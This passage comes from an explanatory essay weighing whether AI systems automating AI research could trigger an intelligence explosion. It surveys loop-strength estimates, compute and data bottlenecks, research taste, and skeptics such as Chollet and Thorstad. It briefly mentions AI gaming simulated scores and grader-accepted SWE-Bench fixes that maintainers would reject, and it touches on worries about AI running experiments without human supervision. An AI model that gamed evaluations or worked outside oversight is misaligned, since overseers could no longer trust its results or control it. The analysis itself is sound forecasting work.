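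So the loop doesn't seem to sustain itself yet, but that conclusion depends heavily on assuming r = 1. If Ho's estimate of tenfold yearly software progress is right and r is about 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7% a point, and the 9% that the survey implies would already exceed it. I wouldn't read much into that, because the survey is nearly the only evidence on the third link.

The strength of the third link is also changing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over the past eighteen months probably understates what the next point will add. In the METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration a very loose first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and compute, but find none of them overwhelming and can't rule out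 a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop can also speed up for a while and then fade. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI becomes very good at improving one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times cheaper, the whole run still costs about half as much as before, because the cost of the other process hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as in making models run faster, and some of those improvements have low limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

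Revenue might keep the loop going when software improvements alone can't. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this financial loop can raise the total above 1 even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. They leave it out of their calibration, partly because it is slower. A company can copy an improved program immediately, but it has to wait for a data centre to be built.

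### How long does each trip around the loop take?

All of these models treat improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a company has to develop an idea, test it and often train a new model before the improvement can contribute to further research. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and his main result is that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

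If every trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, however large the steps become. For example, if each generation takes six months and adds the square of the current capability, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in two years. It stays finite at every later date, whereas a continuous model with the same rule would reach infinity in a finite time.

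A self-improvement loop can speed up if each generation takes less time than the one before. Ord describes an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which artificial researchers double the speed of computers and therefore also their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. When the generation time shrinks quickly enough, the loop can speed up even if the gains stay the same size or shrink slowly, as long as their sum has no upper limit.

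Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but designing a better pretraining method takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of gains if the rest stayed the same. In the r = 2 example, the fifth doubling takes three months. If a company needed at least that long for every generation, the smooth curve would stop being a good guide after about 34 months, when the software would be 32 times as efficient as at the start.

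This leaves a large middle ground between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity by a finite date. The simplest model lacks it, because any growth faster than exponential in that model reaches infinity by a finite date. Ord shows that the percentage growth rate can rise forever without this happening. For example, if capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, then 30%, and the pattern continues, growth is faster than exponential but capability is still finite on every future date. When generation times have a minimum, very fast growth normally takes this form.

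Ord thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Progress would start at the pace of human research and speed up as machines took over and shortened the loop. Once the loop couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential and eventually level off. Growth would never become vertical, but most of the proponents' case for concern would remain. Ord warns that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

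His paper also suggests that an explosion would be hard to foresee. Whether growth heads for infinity depends on the whole future course of the loop, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm it nor rule it out. A loop strength above 1 today is only limited evidence for an explosion, because the strength may change. The available measurements are also rough, and near the boundary a small difference in the true value can lead to a completely different outcome.

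The scale used to measure intelligence also matters. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argues that designing machines may be like chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If an AI improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows barely faster than a straight line. But players usually measure chess strength in Elo points, and Ord notes that Elo is a logarithmic scale. When a player's Elo points rise at a steady rate, the odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially. The same machine can therefore seem to improve slowly on one scale and explosively on another, and nobody has settled which scale is right for intelligence.

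Some scales can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. If an AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test, its time horizon would be infinite, but Ord points out that the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from experience.

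The models may also understate the proponents' case. Most describe AI becoming cheaper to run, which gives a company more researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making each researcher more intelligent.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam calculates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, which is the most pessimistic figure. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies that it would have to be about 1.7 times stronger, since 9% a point falls short of 15% by that factor. A few more generations of models might close that smaller gap, but a tenfold gap probably requires the conceptual breakthrough that Naam says is missing.

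Naam's October 2026 follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, describes the figure as a tentative calibration and sets it beside other evidence of diminishing returns. At OpenAI, the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) used per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship were steady, each doubling of tokens would yield roughly 7% more experiments. Naam also cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. That fits a loop in which AI makes a real contribution but rising difficulty offsets it.

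A curve fitted to figures like these may use the wrong variables. Tokens are a poor measure of research effort, because an agent can use millions of them on routine debugging, and companies use more as they get cheaper. Counting experiments is also a poor way to measure progress, because one well-chosen experiment can be worth more than ten careless ones. The number of experiments also depends on how many chips each researcher gets, so it might barely rise even if AI made researchers much better at their work. The loop's strength depends on how much extra software efficiency comes from extra research effort, and neither tokens nor experiments measure that directly. Better variables could make the loop look stronger than Naam thinks, or weaker if the additional experiments were less useful than the earlier ones.

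Naam's second argument doesn't depend on his calibration. In the simple model, twice as many artificial researchers supply twice as much effort. According to Naam, a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, uses an even stronger assumption: doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam looked at experiments with teams of AI agents and found that, on harder problems, the gains from adding agents were logarithmic at best: each tenfold increase in agents added the same small improvement, or less. If research effort grew that slowly, the loop would fade whatever the value of r, because the effort needed for each doubling would keep multiplying while the effort supplied rose only a little.

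Naam acknowledges that the experiments are few and imperfect. They also test only whether a larger team can solve a problem that a smaller one can't. He accepts that twice as many agents can produce twice as much when their jobs are independent. AI research contains both kinds of work. A thousand agents can easily divide up the testing of a thousand small changes to a training method, but they may not be able to divide up the search for a replacement. His argument is therefore stronger the more that further progress depends on a few hard ideas rather than many small ones.

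## Could shortages of compute, data or research judgement hold the loop back?

Even if a thousand AI agents could divide up a hard problem perfectly, they would still need chips for their experiments, data to train their successors, and good judgement about what to try. A shortage of any of these could slow the loop, and how much it did would depend mainly on whether extra labour could make up for the missing input.

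### Can extra researchers make up for missing chips?

Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a training method will help, so they have to use compute to test it. Because new data centres take so long to build, the fastest takeoff scenarios describe a "software intelligence explosion", in which software keeps improving while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. The AI systems doing the research also need those chips, which leaves fewer for experiments.

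Economists call two inputs complements if each is of little use without the other. A haulage firm with ten lorries gains almost nothing from its hundredth driver. Inputs are substitutes if more of one can replace the other, as with gas and electric heating. The CES production function (short for "constant elasticity of substitution") covers both cases. If the two inputs have equal shares, it is:

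Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is the rate of research output, K is compute, L is labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L).

Suppose output, labour and compute all start at 1, and a company then adds artificial labour without adding compute. Output rises to these levels:

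| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | No limit |

The ceilings come from the compute term, which stays at ½ however much labour the company adds, so each ceiling is ½ to the power of 1/ρ. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 2. When σ is 0.8, ρ is −¼ and the ceiling is 16. This fairly small change in σ therefore raises the ceiling eightfold, but it makes much less difference when labour has grown only tenfold.

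In most industries the elasticity seems to be below 1. Tom Davidson reports in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. He quotes researchers at Epoch AI who cite an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about 5. They concluded that with complements that strong, a software explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

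Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. They tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around the input they have plenty of. A factory might need years to do that, but Davidson thinks fast artificial researchers might need only days or weeks.

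He also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. An unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones early and make every program more efficient, so he would be surprised if they couldn't speed up software progress at least tenfold. This is an intuition, formed partly by talking to AI researchers, and he admits that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which means a ceiling of at least 32. His objections are good reasons to distrust a number borrowed from manufacturing, but they don't include a measurement for AI.

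### What do the companies' own choices show?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and DeepSeek (2023 and 2024). The data include headcounts, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute each company used for training.

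The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and chips for the research they want to do. If chips get cheaper relative to researchers and companies then use far more chips per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. If the mix barely changes, they are probably complements.

Whitfill and Wu applied this method in two ways. The baseline version uses research compute as the input and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At that value, compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of chips would not cap the speed of research.

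The alternative version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current training runs, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. The input is therefore the number of such experiments that a company can afford. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

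The results point in opposite directions because chips became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If the relevant price is that of chips, the share grew as compute got cheaper, so companies were probably using it to replace researchers' work. If the relevant price is that of a large experiment, the share grew as compute got more expensive, so they probably couldn't do without it.

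Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The alternative version therefore effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could be badly wrong if the ratio did change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the results would not be affected, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was stable.

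The baseline result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but these two estimates fall on opposite sides of the boundary at 1. The margin of error around 0.89 does include 1. With equal shares, an elasticity of 0.89 would imply a ceiling of roughly 325, which is too high to matter early on. Cunningham's later paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

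The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments are good enough. If they are, better software eases the bottleneck, because doubling its efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Davidson thinks this undermines the objection, since neither input would then stay fixed. But if useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, greater efficiency doesn't help, because it makes both more powerful by the same factor.

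Davidson argues from history that software progress doesn't need large experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. If those experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and he thinks it didn't. This is fairly strong evidence that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing, because the small experiments of the past decade also got larger every year.

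Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40% after accounting for compute bottlenecks. He defined it as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute counts better software as if it were extra chips.

### Can AI make its own training data?

Companies have already used much of the best text on the internet, so they increasingly create training data. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, describes the two main methods.

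One source of training data is synthetic data, which AI itself produces. A model can generate many maths problems with solutions, a program can check them, and the company can train the next model on only the correct ones. This works because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but it requires a fairly capable model. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that synthetic data became useful for the later stages of training only with GPT-4-class models, because earlier ones such as GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable.

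The other method is to build environments for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model acts in an environment and earns points for good results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours.

Both methods work best in mathematics and coding, where a computer can easily check the result. They are much harder to use for negotiation, running a company, or parts of AI research such as deciding which project to fund. Even in digital work, good environments often depend on scarce experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI developers, told Transformer that there is a limited number of top specialists to hire for tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions. He said that if a company builds environments too quickly, "you'll just produce slop".

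Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, thinks these limits would lengthen a takeoff by several years. AI research includes skills such as designing experiments, running huge computing clusters and making chips, and much of the knowledge behind them exists only in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed expects that a company would need months of recordings, that its first attempt to train on them would fail, and that it would need more time to work out how to use such data.

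A common answer to the shortage of data is that AI will become more sample-efficient, learning more from less data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed vastly more practice. Reed (2026) replies in *The Goodhart Singularity* that greater efficiency doesn't help if there is no relevant data. The text programmers write is the work itself, but most writing about other jobs only describes them, so a model could read every book about presidents without getting any practice at being one.

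Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap. An AI in a data centre can improve its score on a simulated task without getting better at the real one. As a parallel, he cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepts on SWE-Bench, a well-known coding test. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Some information also doesn't exist until an AI enters the market, because customers reveal what they want only by responding to real products.

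AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on external data, according to Transformer. Davidson first responded to the shortage by saying that "the market economy will find a way". He gave a much fuller answer in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), where he distinguishes three possible shortages.

He isn't worried about the quantity of data during a software explosion. Researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, and better software, by definition, lets a model reach the same ability with less data or compute.

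Davidson takes the quality of data more seriously. Companies now improve it largely by extracting what people already know. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples. Once AI is better than the best people, it has to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Davidson accepts that this would be harder, and that much of the past progress in software may have been progress in data. If improving data becomes much harder once an explosion starts, forecasts that extend the past trend, including his own, have been too aggressive.

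The remaining shortage is of written material about new methods. Today's models understand current AI methods so well partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. If an AI invents a better method, nobody will have written about it, so the AI may be worse at using its own invention than at using the older method. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". The AI can fill this gap by writing a large and varied set of examples, but that takes time and compute.

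Davidson argues that both problems would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Forethought gives the example of an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every step took 50% longer, these periods would become six months and a month and a half, so the later step would still be much faster than the earlier one. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

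This reply works only if the handicap is about equal at every step. If the first step took six months and the next took seven, because each new method was further from anything people had written about, progress would slow down. Davidson argues that every new method starts without a human literature, so the handicap should not grow. His argument is reasonable but untested, since nobody has observed even one such step. A reader of his essay suggested that good judgement about a field that keeps changing may itself require learning from very few examples, so AI might need to match people's sample efficiency before an accelerating explosion could begin.

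Reed and Davidson disagree less about AI research than about other fields. AIs doing research at a company work directly on its experiments and can see whether a new method improves a model. Reed's argument applies more strongly to medicine, warfare or business, where AIs in a data centre get little real-world feedback. Davidson answers that good learning methods transfer even when particular skills don't. AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess and Go, and people do physics with a capacity for learning that evolved for life on the savanna. A company could develop a method on coding tasks, test it on games and accounting software, and keep the version that transfers best. For other jobs, he calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from.

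Davidson concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the initial automation of AI research. There is abundant data on writing code but much less on choosing good experiments.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, is central to an argument by Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the Tülu 3 language model. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he proposed a milder alternative to the intelligence explosion. Lambert thinks artificial general intelligence already exists, and he expects AI to take over engineering and much routine research. But he thinks friction will make progress look more like a straight line than an exponential in hindsight.

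Part of the friction comes from the kind of research AI can automate. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test. Whitfill and Wu mention a typical success, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent, whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1%. The best researchers have to combine many such ideas without making the model worse at something else. Lambert estimates that the last 1–3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training. He remembers similar excitement about automated neural network design during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022, but the technique never changed his job.

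In an earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, he gave an example from Tülu 3. His team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also made the model better at mathematics. He calls this a lucky find, which an agent optimising one score would have had little reason to look for.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. Copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas, and somebody has to give them useful work. A researcher can benefit greatly from three or four agents, but few people can organise 30 or 40 each day, and hardly anyone could think of 300 good tasks. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If 10% of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast, even if the rest takes no time. Amdahl's law is the CES function again, with an elasticity of 0.5 and unequal shares.

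The last source of friction he describes is politics inside companies. Human managers decide who gets scarce chips, and he doubts that they would let AI systems run billions of dollars' worth of experiments without supervision. He considers this a minor limit on progress, although it matters more to people who fear losing control of AI.

One reader asked whether the friction in the Amdahl comparison is fixed or just today's bottleneck. If people have to supply the judgement for 10% of the work, AI can speed the work up at most tenfold. If AI learns to do half of that part, the limit rises to twentyfold, and if it learns all of it, this particular limit disappears. Another reader suggested that much research may eventually be divisible into tasks that are easy to check, where companies could use huge numbers of agents with little friction. When a third proposed that models could supply their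 own useful data, someone in the same discussion replied that models are "quite awful" at thinking of it.

Proponents can also argue that a company can train a model's research taste. Every finished experiment shows whether an idea worked, so a model can practise predicting results before seeing them. That seems feasible for small experiments with quick results. It is much harder for the decisions Lambert cares about most, such as whether to pursue a new approach that might take a year and a large share of the company's compute to test.

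Existing evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They also cite a study in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another in which AI showed weaknesses in both taste and execution when it tried to do research alone. These results are evidence against the view that only people can have research taste. They are weaker evidence on whether AI can direct a research programme, because a good individual decision is much easier to identify than a good long-term strategy.

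If AI did acquire excellent research taste, AI progress might speed up a lot. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but they illustrate why taste matters to both sides. Taste limits the loop while it is scarce, but would speed it up if AI companies could copy it.

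### Which bottlenecks would only delay a takeoff?

As Epoch AI points out in a comment, it is more useful to ask how much compute matters than whether it is a bottleneck. Almost every input slows research somewhat when it is scarce. A partial bottleneck reduces the benefit of extra labour, while a hard ceiling caps the total benefit.

Even a partial bottleneck can stop the loop from accelerating. When the elasticity is 1 and the shares are equal, research output has no ceiling, but doubling the labour raises it by only about 41%. With a fixed supply of chips, r would then have to be above 2, rather than above 1, for the loop to speed up. Several of the estimates of r in the previous section are not that high.

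A hard ceiling, by contrast, can allow a short burst of rapid progress. Suppose research effort has been tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and unlimited artificial labour suddenly raises it to a ceiling of 16 times its previous level, where it stays. In the simple model, the first year would bring about 2.7 years of progress at the earlier pace, whatever the value of r. The second year would bring only about 0.6, because effort would have stopped growing while ideas kept getting harder to find. If the ceiling allowed effort only to double, even the first year would be barely faster than normal.

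Davidson thinks a ceiling would probably matter only late in the explosion. In the least favourable case in his preferred range, ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research about 10 times faster, compared with 32 times without a ceiling. That difference is already considerable, though 10 times the present pace would still be alarming. With 100,000 times the labour, research would be 20 times faster with the ceiling and 316 times faster without it.

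Most of the data problems seem likely to delay the loop rather than slow it down. If companies need years to collect examples of good research judgement, full automation will arrive later, but the loop could be just as fast once it starts. The paradigm tax would probably lengthen the explosion, but a five-month takeoff would still last under a year if it took twice as long. Office politics could also delay a takeoff, but a company would have a strong reason to give its artificial researchers more chips if they were saving more compute than they used. Lack of taste is harder to classify, because it would only cause a delay if AI can learn taste from experience but would be a lasting limit if some of it has to come from people.

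Of the three shortages, a shortage of compute is the most likely to prevent a software explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better software helps only up to a level set by the size of the training run. With a fixed supply of chips, capabilities would stop rising however clever the artificial researchers were. The truth is probably less extreme, but Davidson suggests that software's dependence on large training runs could halve r, which might be enough to stop the loop from accelerating.

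Even then, the slower loop through revenue and new chips could continue, though money alone might not sustain it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. A loop that has to wait for buildings and power would probably take years to do what a software explosion might do in months.

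## On what grounds do skeptics treat self-improvement as minor?

A skeptic who points to shortages of chips or data has to show how severe they are. Skeptics also try to settle the matter more directly, by arguing that intelligence depends too much on its surroundings to improve itself very far, that nobody has given good evidence for explosive growth, that AI affects the world only when people deploy it, and that AI has helped to build AI for years without causing explosive growth.

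### Can a mind outgrow its culture?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. Yudkowsky answered it point by point the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

Chollet argues that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system. People think with the help of language, books, mathematics, computers and one another, and most human ability lies in these shared tools. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would probably have learned a single language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't make a factory produce more. Because it takes a whole civilisation to build human-level AI, Chollet concludes that one such AI could not design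 something smarter than itself, any more than one person could. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang came to a similar conclusion in the New Yorker in March 2021, writing that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its hidden assumptions (reported by Olsen in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). The response *Until Its Time Comes* says Chiang believes that recursive self-improvement happens to human civilisation as a whole and not to individuals.

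Both writers take self-improvement into account. They accept that better tools help people make better tools, but they consider an intelligence explosion inside a single machine very unlikely.

Chollet also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. He infers that general intelligence doesn't exist, and that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is full of regularities, so most of those possible problems never come up. He illustrates this with a coin that has an unknown but fixed chance of landing heads. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next flip at:

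(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about 67%. A rule that always answers 73% is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and bad for most others. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn that another coin lands heads only 7% of the time. A person is more general still, because they would notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. An AI could be more general than people in the same sense, without being good at every conceivable problem.

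That answers the theorem but not the point about culture. Yudkowsky's best evidence on culture is the game of Go. Players built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and even the most talented person couldn't rediscover it alone. AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it in three days by playing against itself. He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. Large groups of people evidently combine their abilities rather badly, so a civilisation's achievements don't set an upper limit for one system.

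Yudkowsky asks why designing AI should be different from Go. One reason is that every game of Go has a clear winner, whereas a computer can measure only some of the results of AI research.

Chollet overstates his case in claiming that self-improving systems don't achieve exponential growth in practice. As MIRI points out, the world economy has grown exponentially, but only by a few percent a year, so it refutes Chollet's claim without making an intelligence explosion more likely. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that science has recently advanced at a steady pace, though he blames human bureaucracy.

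Chollet's least convincing claim is that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but still use ordinary computers for their experiments. He guesses that progress might become only 50 times as fast, because the experiments would hold them back. If Chollet were right, the speed of progress would stay about the same.

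Chollet's argument is also much stronger against a lone seed AI than against a company full of artificial researchers. The company's AIs would have civilisation's books, code and computers, as well as one another. If culture is what makes people capable, a large population of fast-thinking AIs could learn from that culture and add to it. That leaves his claim that bottlenecks elsewhere in the system will hold back self-improvement, which depends on how severe those bottlenecks are.

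Chollet has kept to that claim. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said that it typically doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system turns another part into a bottleneck. He seems willing to credit machines with some ability to adapt. In a 2025 comment that Willison reproduces, he describes ARC-AGI-1, his own puzzle test, as the most basic possible test of the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and says that a system that passes has some of that ability. But Thompson quotes him as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision".

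A machine-generated summary on the site Summify describes Chollet's AI lab as prioritizing recursive self-improvement and trying to remove people from the loop. The summary is weak evidence, but even if accurate, it wouldn't contradict his earlier position, because he always accepted that self-improvement loops exist and denied only that they lead to an intelligence explosion.

Chiang wrote his essay before coding agents became part of everyday AI research, and it is unclear whether he has changed his mind. In an interview at the time, he also suggested that most fears about technology are fears about how capitalism will use it. That view comes closer to calling self-improvement irrelevant, since the danger would come from AI's owners however the AI was made. But a proponent of the takeoff argument could agree about the owners and still worry about self-improvement, because competing companies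 are trying to automate AI research.

### Has anyone met the burden of proof?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the further claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours, but he doesn't claim that such an intelligence explosion is impossible.

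For an AI takeoff to happen, rapid growth would have to last. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. He cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion.

He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it should start with a low probability and needs unusually strong evidence.
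2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Growth eventually runs into physical limits, such as energy supply and the size of atoms.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

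Thorstad then argues that the best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis are too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers' main evidence that smarter designers build proportionally smarter machines is the example of Alan Turing. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so the example provides little evidence about later growth.

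His criticism of Bostrom is more mathematical. In Bostrom's model, intelligence I grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by resistance to improvement. If the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, and resistance is constant, the growth rate is proportional to I and growth is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that resistance falls as 1/I. The rate is then proportional to I ÷ (1/I), or I², and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date.

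Bostrom bases this assumption on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, combined with advances in software. He supposes that researchers achieved such doublings with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which means resistance was rising, at least for hardware.

This is a good objection to Bostrom's argument, but the same figures don't rule out an explosion. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times. In the simple model of the loop, that makes the returns to research effort, r, about 5, far above the threshold of 1. So if the chips had done the research themselves, progress in the model would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. The model leaves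 out the years it takes to build chip factories.

The evidence on some of Thorstad's other premises has changed since he wrote. He suggested that algorithms might already be close to the best achievable. That now looks unlikely, because the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected put software progress at 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. Physical limits on transistors haven't stopped AI companies from getting more computing power, since they could buy more chips. His warning about bottlenecks looks stronger, given the cancelled data centres and the difficulty of obtaining good data.

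The premise about slow gains in intelligence has become weaker. Ord notes that chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating can mean an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad also invited defenders to name a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, is a candidate because it has grown roughly exponentially for years. But an AI that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent, so Thorstad could still ask what it shows about intelligence.

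How much evidence proponents need also depends on what they claim. Thorstad distinguishes the claim he disputes from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Many proponents now worry about something like a decade of AI progress in a year, which doesn't require growth to continue until machines are thousands of times as intelligent as people. Thorstad's doubts apply to that claim too, but less strongly.

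The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, adds that a lack of proof is not a reason to assume safety. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites economist Tyler Cowen's article on Covid-19 from 3 March 2020. Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extended the curve of infections, from "base-raters", who thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The base-raters' rule was sensible but failed when it mattered most. One example picked in hindsight can't show how often the rule fails, and the project also mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's comet, which came to nothing. But the Covid example does show why someone might prepare for an outcome before anyone has proved it likely.

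Thorstad gives an intelligence explosion a low probability but doesn't call it irrelevant. He writes that if it were coming, the runaway profits of AI companies would be among the most important policy issues of the day. He also thinks that without it, people who warn of an AI catastrophe must do more to explain how any one system could come to dominate the world, how it could destroy humanity, and why people should act now.

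### Does the speed of research matter if deployment is slow?

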